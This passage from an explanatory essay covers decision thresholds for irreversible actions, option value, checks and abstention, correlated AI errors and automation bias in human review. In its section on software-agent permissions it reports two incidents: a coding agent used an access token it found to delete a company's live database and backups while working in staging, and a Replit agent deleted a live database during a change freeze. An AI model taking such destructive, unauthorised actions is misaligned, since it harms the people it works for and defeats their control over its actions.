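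There is little evidence on the size of these values. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that quasi-option value justified preserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits properly. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed only 158 people about a hypothetical choice to improve the water in an Iowa lake. They estimated that the cost of committing now, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75% of respondents' average willingness to pay. These studies don't provide a general rule for how much to raise a threshold, so each institution has to estimate d and the quality of future evidence for its own decisions.

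### When irreversibility adds nothing

Waiting raises the threshold only if the decision-maker will learn something that could change the choice while there is still time to act on it. If doctors would learn nothing more about a patient's chances from later examinations, waiting has no quasi-option value, even if the treatment is permanent. The same is true if an investigation will finish only after an offer has expired.

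Evidence can also be too weak to change the decision. Suppose a recommendation is 99.5% likely to be right, and tomorrow's signal is right 60% of the time. An unfavourable signal would lower the probability only to 99.3%, still above the ordinary threshold of 85% for acting tomorrow, when the gain will have shrunk to 9 units. The decision-maker would act whatever the signal was, so waiting loses a tenth of the gain.

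If waiting would not produce useful evidence, irreversibility affects the threshold only through L. A permanent injury is usually worse than a temporary one because it lasts longer, and L should reflect that. But two actions with the same G and L have the same threshold, even if only one of the losses is permanent. An institution that adds a further safety margin because an action is irreversible should be able to name the evidence it is waiting for.

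A decision to wait should include an end date. If the question is still open tomorrow, the same choice arises again, and a cautious institution may keep postponing it. If each day of delay destroys a tenth of the remaining gain, less than half is left after a week. Each extra day is justified only by what it is likely to reveal, not by the time already spent waiting.

### When the prospect of learning favours acting

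For an all-or-nothing choice of the kind that Arrow, Fisher and Henry analysed, the prospect of learning more never strengthens the case for acting now. Choices of degree are more complicated. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need changing when a planner can develop part of the land. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) gave a condition for whether learning favours caution, and a savings problem in which it may not.

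In that problem, spending is the irreversible act, because someone who saves can still spend later but cannot recover money already spent. Suppose someone has 100 units to spread over three periods and values consuming c units in a period at −1/c, so consuming very little in any period is very bad. Money saved in the first period keeps its value, but money saved in the second either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal probability. If she will not learn the outcome before dividing her savings between the last two periods, she should save 71.1 units at the start. If she will learn it, she should save 70.3. She spends slightly more when she expects to learn the outcome, because she can then use her savings better and needs less of them to protect the later periods.

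Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such exceptions are rare. In the savings problem, the exception arises because the saver cares more about avoiding a lean period than about her total over time. It disappears if gains and losses in different periods simply add up, as economists usually assume for investments. Narain and colleagues also dispute two attempts to state exactly when learning favours caution, arguing that it can do so even when the proposed conditions fail. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that learning favours caution if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The savings example therefore matters for decisions such as how much of a reserve to spend, but has little bearing on whether to operate on a patient.

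A preference for keeping options open could favour a larger investment over a smaller one. Narain and colleagues consider a firm that must commit to a factory size before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a small factory lets the firm produce a wider range of quantities, but if they cannot, a large factory does.

A more common exception arises when acting is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner will learn about the land whether or not anyone develops it. Suppose instead that an adviser recommends a new treatment, that trying it is the only way to find out whether it works, and that the first attempt will settle the question for 20 later patients of the same type. With a G of 10 and an L of 50 for each patient, treating the first is worthwhile overall when 21 × 10 × p exceeds 50 × (1 − p),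 or when p is above 19%. The ordinary threshold for that patient alone is 83%. Between those two figures, the first patient bears an expected loss for the benefit of the others, which the calculation cannot justify without the patient's consent.

Learning by acting can also encourage restraint. In *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, Attanasi and Montesano (2011) model a planner who learns both from outside research and from developing part of the land. In some cases, this planner preserves more land than one who learns only from research. Someone who would otherwise have built on an entire site may build on part of it, see how tourists and residents respond, and leave the rest undeveloped in case preservation turns out to be more valuable.

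### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can also destroy an option. When a clot causes a stroke, brain tissue keeps dying until blood flow returns, but the drug that dissolves the clot can cause fatal bleeding. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving the drug immediately gains 40 units if the stroke was caused by a clot and loses 10 if it was not. If the doctor must decide without a scan, the threshold for treating is 20%. If a fast scan can identify the cause and the delay preserves 90% of the gain, the threshold for treating immediately rises to 10/14, or 71%. If the scan is slow and the delay preserves only 30%, the threshold is 10/38, or 26%. A doctor who is 50% sure that a clot caused the stroke should therefore wait for the fast scan but not for the slow one.

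The harm from a missed chance thus makes G larger, which lowers the ordinary threshold, and d smaller, which reduces the extra certainty that waiting can justify. For example, an adviser might recommend disconnecting a hospital's records system because an intruder seems about to copy it. Disconnecting it needlessly does 1 unit of harm through lost time, and stopping a real theft gains 20. Once the intruder has the records, nobody can make them private again, so a delay destroys the whole gain. The threshold therefore stays at 1/21, or about 5%, similar to the pilot's threshold for a collision alarm.

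The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy. Governments that delay cutting emissions may avoid spending money they could never recover, but the climate keeps warming while they wait, and that may also be irreversible. A government therefore has to compare the losses each choice would cause before new evidence arrives.

A claim that a decision is urgent needs its own evidence, because it is a claim about d, the share of the gain that delay would preserve. In the example with a G of 10 and an L of 50, a recommendation that is 90% likely to be right justifies acting now only if delay would preserve less than 44% of the gain. An adviser that exaggerates urgency can therefore cause premature action even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Institutions can check such claims against past cases by recording how much of the gain was still available when someone waited.

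### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has its own rule for uncertain and irreversible harm, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This weak version of the principle fits the threshold formula well. Preventing a very large harm at a modest cost means a large G and a small L, so acting makes sense even at a low probability.

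Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that such a rule forbids every course of action, because each carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market avoids its side effects but leaves some patients to die of the disease. Similarly, treating a stroke may kill the patient, and so may leaving it untreated, so a rule against risking irreversible harm forbids both.

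Defenders can answer that the two courses are rarely equal. A regulator who delays a drug can approve it next year, but an extinct species can't be brought back. This is a good reply when it is true, but it requires comparing how much each course would destroy, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary. In the stroke example, the comparison gives a different answer for each scan, although both involve a risk of irreversible harm. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower principle for irreversible harms, close to Arrow and Fisher's position, under which society pays something to keep its options open.

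A defender of precaution might also say that it is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Waiting may still help in those cases because, as the OECD notes, it may reveal the probabilities. A rough range can also be enough. If a recommendation is between 60% and 90% likely to be right and the threshold for acting now is 98%, a more exact estimate is unnecessary. But Sunstein's objection also applies to a blanket rule of assuming the worst, because someone can imagine a catastrophe from waiting as easily as from acting.

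### Whether AI systems neglect option value

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, claims that AI systems built to maximise expected value are biased towards irreversible actions. Citing Arrow and Fisher, and Dixit and Pindyck, Li argues that such systems treat each decision as a single calculation, and so commit too early and undervalue the options they destroy. Li concludes that optimisation is the wrong approach when errors are unrecoverable, and that humans should lead such decisions with support from AI.

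This is mistaken as a claim about expected value, because a system that maximised expected value over the whole sequence of decisions would take full account of the lost option. Every threshold in the waiting model comes from choosing the course with the highest expected value when waiting is one of the courses. Pindyck gets his result the same way, by comparing the expected profit from building now with that from waiting. He also solves a more general version with dynamic programming, a standard method for finding the sequence of decisions with the highest expected value.

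Li is right about systems that consider only one decision at a time. For example, a classifier might recommend acting whenever the probability exceeds L/(L+G). With a G of 10, an L of 50 and a probability of 90%, it would recommend an action worth 4 units when waiting would be worth 8.1. Many advisers work like this because their developers trained them on cases labelled only "act" or "do not act", never "wait". Replacing the optimiser with a person would not help if the person faced the same two choices. Adding "wait" to the options, with an estimate of what waiting would preserve and reveal, addresses the fault directly.

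Language models are a separate case because their developers do not program them to calculate the expected value of each recommendation. Whether they neglect option value has to be tested, and Li's argument is theoretical. Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward, which is a bad sign. But models that declined a question in that experiment could not answer it later, so it did not test whether they account for the value of waiting. A direct test would give a model pairs of cases that differ only in whether useful evidence will arrive tomorrow. A model that accounted for the value of waiting would recommend immediate action less often when evidence was coming, but only if the evidence could change the decision.

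## Checking, trying on a small scale, or abstaining

Someone who receives a recommendation can usually check it or try it on a small scale, as well as follow it, refuse it or wait for news. For example, a doctor can order a test, and a company can try a new policy in one branch. An unsure adviser can also pass the case to someone else. Each of these options takes time, money or effort, and each changes how likely it must be that the recommendation is right before anyone acts on it.

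### When a check is worth its cost

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 article, replaces the single action threshold with two. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

Suppose a check has sensitivity s and specificity c, and costs k units, including any harm that the check itself does. Someone who checks first, and acts only if the result is favourable, gains on average

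psG − (1 − p)(1 − c)L − k.

This is better than doing nothing when

p > ((1 − c)L + k)/((1 − c)L + sG).

Acting unchecked saves the cost k and also gains G in the warranted cases that the check would have blocked, but it loses L in the unwarranted cases that the check would have caught. It is better than checking when

p > (cL − k)/(cL + (1 − s)G).

Suppose G is 10, L is 50, and a check is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, but using it subtracts 0.5 units. Checking first is then worth 14p − 5.5 units on average, and acting unchecked is worth 60p − 50. The best choice is to do nothing when p is below 39%, check when it is between 39% and 97%, and act unchecked when it is above 97%. Without the check, the threshold for acting would be 83%. When p is 90%, acting unchecked gains 4 units on average and checking first gains 7.1.

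In most cases outside the checking range, the result could not change the decision. A favourable result from this check multiplies the odds by nine, and an unfavourable one divides them by nine. If the probability is 30%, a favourable result raises it only to 79%, which is too low to act. If it is 99%, an unfavourable result lowers it to 92%, which is still high enough to act.

Multiplying both G and L by ten leaves the 83% threshold where it was, but it widens the checking range if the check still costs 0.5:

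| G and L | Check above | Act unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 71% | 87% |
| 10 and 50 | 39% | 97% |
| 100 and 500 | 36% | 98% |

How much to check thus depends on the size of the stakes, while their ratio sets the bar for acting. If G is below 0.75 and L is five times G, this check is never worth doing. At very high stakes the range stops widening, because even an effortless check is useless when neither result would change the decision.

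An adviser too unreliable to follow can still be useful because it shows where to check. For example, the adviser that was 90% accurate at a base rate of 10% flagged 180 of 1,000 cases, half of them wrongly. With a G of 10 and an L of 50, following all 180 flags loses 3,600 units, and checking all 1,000 cases without the adviser loses 4,100. But checking only the flagged cases gains 270 units. The 90 cases that pass are each 90% likely to warrant action, and checking them again raises the total gain to 549 units.

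### Why a second model may be a poor check

These gains depend on the check's errors being independent of the adviser's. Suppose the check is another AI model that is also right 90% of the time but errs in 60% of the cases where the adviser errs. If the adviser's recommendation is 50% likely to be right and the second model agrees with it, the probability rises only to 61%, compared with 90% for an independent check. The checking range shrinks from 39–97% to 77–95%, so the second model is useless for the 180 flagged cases.

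When the second model contradicts the adviser, the odds that the adviser is right still fall by a factor of nine, as they would with an independent check, though contradictions are rarer. An institution that runs two similar models should therefore stop when they disagree, but it should gain little confidence when they agree.

Researchers have partly measured how similar the errors of real models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were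 more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone, so human errors are a more informative baseline than random choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters, though that range comes from other research on other questions. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters removes about 15% of the variance of the error if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and 53% if the correlation is 0.2.

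Taking a vote among many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The vote weighted weak and strong models equally, but the majority answer of 15 reasonably accurate models would still have been right close to 100% of the time if their errors had been independent. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 attempts one will often be right by luck, and nobody knows beforehand which one.

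A check is better when its errors have different causes from the adviser's. If an adviser recommends surgery after reading a scan, a tissue sample is more useful than another model's reading of the same scan. If an agent recommends deleting a folder of duplicates, a short program can compare the files byte by byte. Even a careful human reviewer shares the adviser's errors if both work from the same mistaken record.

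### Advisers that abstain

An adviser can also decline to recommend anything and leave the case to someone else. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should do this. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for declining, the program should answer only when its best guess has a probability of at least 1 − t of being right. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the cut-off is 90%. No other rule produces fewer errors for the same number of refusals, provided that the program's probabilities are correct.

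When the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, the rule needs two cut-offs. Suppose that passing a case to an expert always leads to the right decision but lowers the payoff by k. The adviser should then abstain when the probability that action is warranted is between k/G and 1 − k/L. If G is 10, L is 50 and k is 2, the cut-offs are 20% and 96%. The two formulas are Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for a check that never errs.

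Real experts make mistakes, and they are better at some cases than others. Suppose an adviser is right about 85% of kidney scans and 92% of chest scans, while the doctor who takes over is right about 75% and 98%. With a 90% cut-off, the adviser would keep the chest scans and hand over the kidney scans, although the doctor is better at chest scans and worse at kidney scans. Methods called *learning to defer* avoid this by training the adviser on the expert's past decisions as well as on the outcomes, so that it hands over the cases the expert handles better. With equal numbers of each scan, handing over the chest scans instead would raise the share of right decisions from 83.5% to 91.5%.

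Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, apply a similar idea to an adviser that comments after an expert's initial judgement. The adviser estimates how likely its advice is to be right, how likely the expert's own decision is to be right, and how likely the expert is to accept a contradiction. It comments only if the expected improvement justifies the time the expert would spend on the disagreement. In simulations based on real data, this added more value than conventional advisers did and avoided making the expert worse. The system needs a record of each expert's decisions, confidence and responses to advice, which few institutions have. The expert also can't tell whether silence means that the adviser's assessment matches theirs or that it predicts they would ignore a warning. Withholding a warning for the second reason would be dangerous when the action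 is irreversible and L is large.

*Conformal methods* work even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The adviser gives a set of possible answers, and its developers use past cases to make the set just large enough to include the right answer, say, 95% of the time. This rate holds for new cases as long as they come from the same population as the past ones. If the set contains only "act", the adviser recommends acting, and if it contains both "act" and "do not act", the adviser abstains. But the 95% is an average over all cases. Suppose the adviser abstains in 900 of 1,000 cases. Those sets include both answers and so cannot be wrong, so all 50 permitted errors could fall among the 100 definite answers, making half of them wrong. A user who needs 95% certainty for each action has to measure the error rate among the definite recommendations to act.

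Language models can abstain by saying so, but many do it badly. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 sets of questions, including some questions that lacked necessary information, rested on false assumptions or had no agreed answer. When they should have abstained, the models did so anywhere from nearly always on one set to almost never on another. Larger models were no better, and training models to reason made them worse at abstaining even though it made their answers more accurate. A careful instruction in the prompt helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often give an answer even when their internal signals indicate that a problem has no solution.

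Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared small open models with 83 people. Some of the questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. Every reasoning model was worse than the people at recognising when to abstain. The models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their written reasoning but kept going. Rewarding models for stopping once they had determined whether information was missing improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%.

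The fault therefore looks like a product of training that rewards answers, and developers can reduce it. But a question with a missing number is an easy case, because nobody could answer it. Most irreversible decisions have an uncertain answer, and to abstain properly an adviser must compare the probability with the loss ratio. Wang and colleagues found that models hardly did this when the penalty for a wrong answer changed. Abstention also helps only if somebody competent takes the case. If a hospital has no specialist on duty at night, an adviser that abstains has in effect recommended doing nothing.

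### When advice displaces inquiry

People often receive AI advice before they have finished investigating, and the advice may lead them to stop. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses this mathematically. A decision-maker starts with beliefs about the state of the world, hears the advice, and chooses how much more information to buy before acting. Chen and colleagues ask whether the advice improves the final action, leaving aside the cost of the investigation.

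When there are only two possible states, advice never makes the final action worse on average, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. Advice can make someone investigate less, but it cannot shift their attention from one distinction to another. This result applies to the simplest threshold model, in which acting is either warranted or not.

With three states, advice can do harm. In the paper's example, 30% of patients are low-risk and gain 1 unit from a treatment, 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful and lose 3, and 10% are severely ill and gain 3. Without advice, a doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding. The adviser identifies the severely ill patients perfectly but does not distinguish between the other two groups.

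| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit to patients | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The doctor treats everyone the adviser flags. Among the remaining patients, treatment would harm two-thirds and help the others only a little, so investigating them is no longer worth the effort. The low-risk patients an investigation would have found go untreated, and the average benefit falls by 17.6%, even though the adviser never makes a mistake.

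Whether this counts as harm depends on who bears the burden of investigating. If the 0.244 units represent money and discomfort that the patients avoid by skipping the tests, the patients are better off with the advice. If the units represent the doctor's time, the doctor gains and the patients lose. A hospital that judges an adviser by how much work it saves would miss the patients' loss.

Advice can also spread attention too thinly. Chen and colleagues describe a triage system with three urgent categories, each worth 30 units if correctly identified, and a routine one worth 5. Without advice, the decision-maker concentrates on telling the urgent categories apart. Advice that makes the routine category look more likely draws attention to it, and the average value of the final decisions falls, though only by 0.6%. Advice cannot lower the average value in this way if all the categories matter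 equally, at least under the paper's standard measure of information costs.

A better adviser does not necessarily remove the problem. The paper shows that wherever harmful advice is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Decisions worsen at first because the adviser becomes good enough to discourage investigation before it is good enough to replace it. An institution that upgrades its adviser should therefore record the adviser's accuracy and also how many tests and file reviews people carry out before and after the upgrade.

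These results are theorems and worked examples, not observations of doctors. They assume that people know how reliable the advice is and draw the right conclusions from it, so the harm does not come from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. One remedy is for the expert to form a judgement before hearing the advice, as in the arrangement that Wolczynski and colleagues study. The advice then cannot replace the inquiry behind that first judgement, but the institution loses the time that earlier advice would have saved.

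### Trying an action on a small scale

If an action can be divided, carrying out part of it can serve as the check. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, define *testing value* as how much better a decision-maker does when acting can also reveal information than when information comes only from outside sources. They assume that a larger step is more likely to reveal the truth. For example, felling a few trees gives little evidence about whether a species will survive the loss of the forest, but the evidence improves as more are felled.

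This creates a conflict, because a larger trial also does more of the irreversible damage. Suppose an adviser recommends a new policy for 1,000 customers, with a total G of 10 and a total L of 50. The company tries it on some of them and extends it to the rest unless the trial exposes a fault. With invented detection rates, and assuming that a good policy always passes, the results are:

| Share of customers in the trial | Chance of exposing a bad policy | Average loss if the policy is bad | Probability needed to start |
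|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 47.5 | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 27.5 | 73% |
| 30% | 90% | 18.5 | 65% |
| 60% | 99% | 30.2 | 75% |
| No trial | 0% | 50 | 83% |

The smallest trial is nearly worthless because it rarely reveals a fault, so the company usually goes on to impose a bad policy on everyone else. The 30% trial works best in this example. A small trial would be far better if it were certain to reveal a fault, because a 1% trial would then lower the required probability to about 5%.

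Small trials are least likely to reveal rare or slow harms. If a policy ruins one customer in a hundred, a trial with ten customers has a 90% chance of showing nothing. If the harm takes years to appear, the company will extend the policy to more customers long before then. Some actions, such as withdrawing a patient's life support, cannot be tried on a small scale.

### Permissions for software agents

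Software agents take thousands of small steps, most of them reversible, so it makes sense to base their permissions on how easily each step can be undone. An agent might read files and edit a copy of a program without asking, but need approval to delete live data, send a message or pay a bill.

The upper checking threshold gives a rough rule for when an agent should ask a person before paying. Suppose an interruption costs a dollar's worth of the person's time and, optimistically, that the person catches every mistake. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the possible loss, exceeds $1. An agent that is right 99% of the time should ask before any payment that could lose more than $100, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can risk up to $1,000 without asking. The limit has to apply to the total as well as to single payments, or an agent could spend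 $9,900 in a hundred payments of $99 without asking.

An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen without such limits. PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

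PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, and sent Railway a deletion command. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but commands sent by software took effect at once. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder blamed this arrangement more than the model.

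Railway recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS got its data back, although the OECD entry, whose summary is machine-written, lists significant data loss. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. The deletion was reversible only because of copies that the agent could not destroy, and nothing could undo the outage.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, and its own agent now submits destructive steps for a person's review. Abdelwahab summarizes the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Approval can stop a wrong action, while the delay only reduces L if somebody notices in time, but the delay has almost no downside when the deletion was right. Narrower tokens would have helped even if nobody had been watching, because an agent with access only to the staging copy could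 not have reached the live data.

Technical limits of this kind are more reliable than instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. The agent still had access to change the live system despite the freeze.

Developers are also trying to make models respect limits they could get around. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*) and requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

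The rule about failing makes sense when a failed task leaves things as they were and a person can take over, because failure then only causes delay, while a breach may do permanent damage. It is less clear that the rule would have saved PocketOS's database. The token was valid and Railway's system accepted the command, so the agent may not have broken any written rule. The rule can also do harm when failing is itself irreversible. For example, an agent guarding a hospital's records at night may see an intruder copying them but lack permission to disconnect the system. The hospital can deal with that case by granting permission for that one action in advance.

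## Whether human approval catches wrong advice

A rule that a person must approve every irreversible action assumes that the person will stop many of the wrong ones. The example of the agent's payments assumed that the person would stop all of them. The rule's benefit depends on how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations.

Let e be the share of an adviser's recommendations that are wrong, and a the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong one. The share of recommendations that lead to a wrong action is then e × a. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, e is 5%. A reviewer who approves 80% of wrong recommendations lets 40 of the 50 through, so the rate of wrong actions falls only from 5% to 4%. The table shows results for other values of a, assuming the reviewer approves every right recommendation.

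| Wrong recommendations approved | Wrong actions per 1,000 recommendations | Approved actions that are right | Loss ratio at which acting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 95.0% | 19 |
| 80% | 40 | 96.0% | 24 |
| 50% | 25 | 97.4% | 38 |
| 20% | 10 | 99.0% | 95 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 99.7% | 380 |

A weak reviewer also makes asking less worthwhile. With a perfect reviewer, the agent that was right 99% of the time had to ask before any payment that could lose more than $100. If the reviewer approves 80% of wrong payments, each consultation prevents only a fifth as much loss, so asking is worth its $1 cost only when a payment could lose more than $500. Payments that could lose between $100 and $500 are no safer than before, so the company has to limit them in some other way.

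Human approval can increase the number of wrong actions if an institution uses it to justify a less accurate adviser. Suppose a hospital accepts an adviser that is wrong 7% of the time instead of 5% because a doctor must approve each recommendation. If the doctor approves 80% of the wrong ones, 5.6% of all recommendations lead to a wrong action, more than the 5% that the better adviser would cause with no doctor.

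### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, into two forms. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A clearer display might help with the weak form, but it will do little for the strong form because the person already knows of the evidence.

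In a 1992 flight simulator experiment, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Automation bias can also make people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. An approval rule does not prevent these omissions, because the reviewer has no recommendation to assess.

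The opposite error is to reject correct advice. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people discount an algorithm they have seen err, even though it performs better than they do. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors assessing videos of the gullet for changes in its lining disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

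People may respond differently to advice to act and advice to hold back. Elder and colleagues (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, asked participants to decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with advice from a highly reliable AI, a less reliable one or none. Participants undervalued the AI's advice, and it helped them mainly by telling them when not to bet. Those with the more reliable AI followed advice to pass more often than those with the less reliable one, but were no more likely to follow advice to bet. If this held generally, it would be reassuring for irreversible actions, but the experiment's payments encouraged betting, so participants may have needed help mostly with restraint.

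### Experiments with wrong advice

In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors probably lowered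 those doctors' scores by more than the average.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated this by randomly choosing the consultations in which doctors could see an AI assistant's diagnoses. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant produced diagnoses in all of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

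The difference was not statistically significant. If the estimates are roughly right, though, more than two-thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions came from doctors making the same mistake independently. Curing automation bias would then still leave a, the chance of approving a wrong recommendation, at almost 40%, because the cases that mislead the adviser also mislead the reviewer. (The assistant was useful overall. Doctors who saw its suggestions included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, against 62.3% without them.)

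Doctors who have already found the right answer do better, but they still give it up fairly often when the AI is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer.

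Published rates of automation bias can look much lower than this because they use a different denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among medical experts assessing tissue samples, because wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. But those 560 include every case in which the advice was right. The same calculation would give a rate of 17 in 736, or 2%, for the dermatology study. An institution that used such a figure for *a* would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch wrong advice.

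The highest approval rates come from people without special expertise. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to give either the correct answer or the tempting one at random. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. A reviewer who followed advice at these rates would stop 10 wrong actions and block 69 right ones among the 1,000 recommendations above. Review would be worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong action were at least about seven times the gain from a right one.

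Their deference made some sense, however. Participants without ChatGPT solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With access to it, they solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, an assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their average score. Their confidence also rose by 11.7 percentage points, although half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

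Experienced reviewers resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but it still often misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

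Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it, according to a 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, since researchers cannot deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but it did not measure what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

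Reviewers can also fail to notice that a whole system is faulty. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to the EU Policy Lab's summary (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it had been programmed to be fair. Their approval was therefore no evidence that a recommendation was fair.

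### Time, workload and rare errors

Time pressure does not always make people defer more. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no limit. Time pressure did reduce accuracy on a question without AI, from 46.9% to 32.6%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned correct judgements about as often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Neither experiment is strong evidence about soldiers who review a proposed target in a few seconds, because they may have no time to find any contrary evidence.

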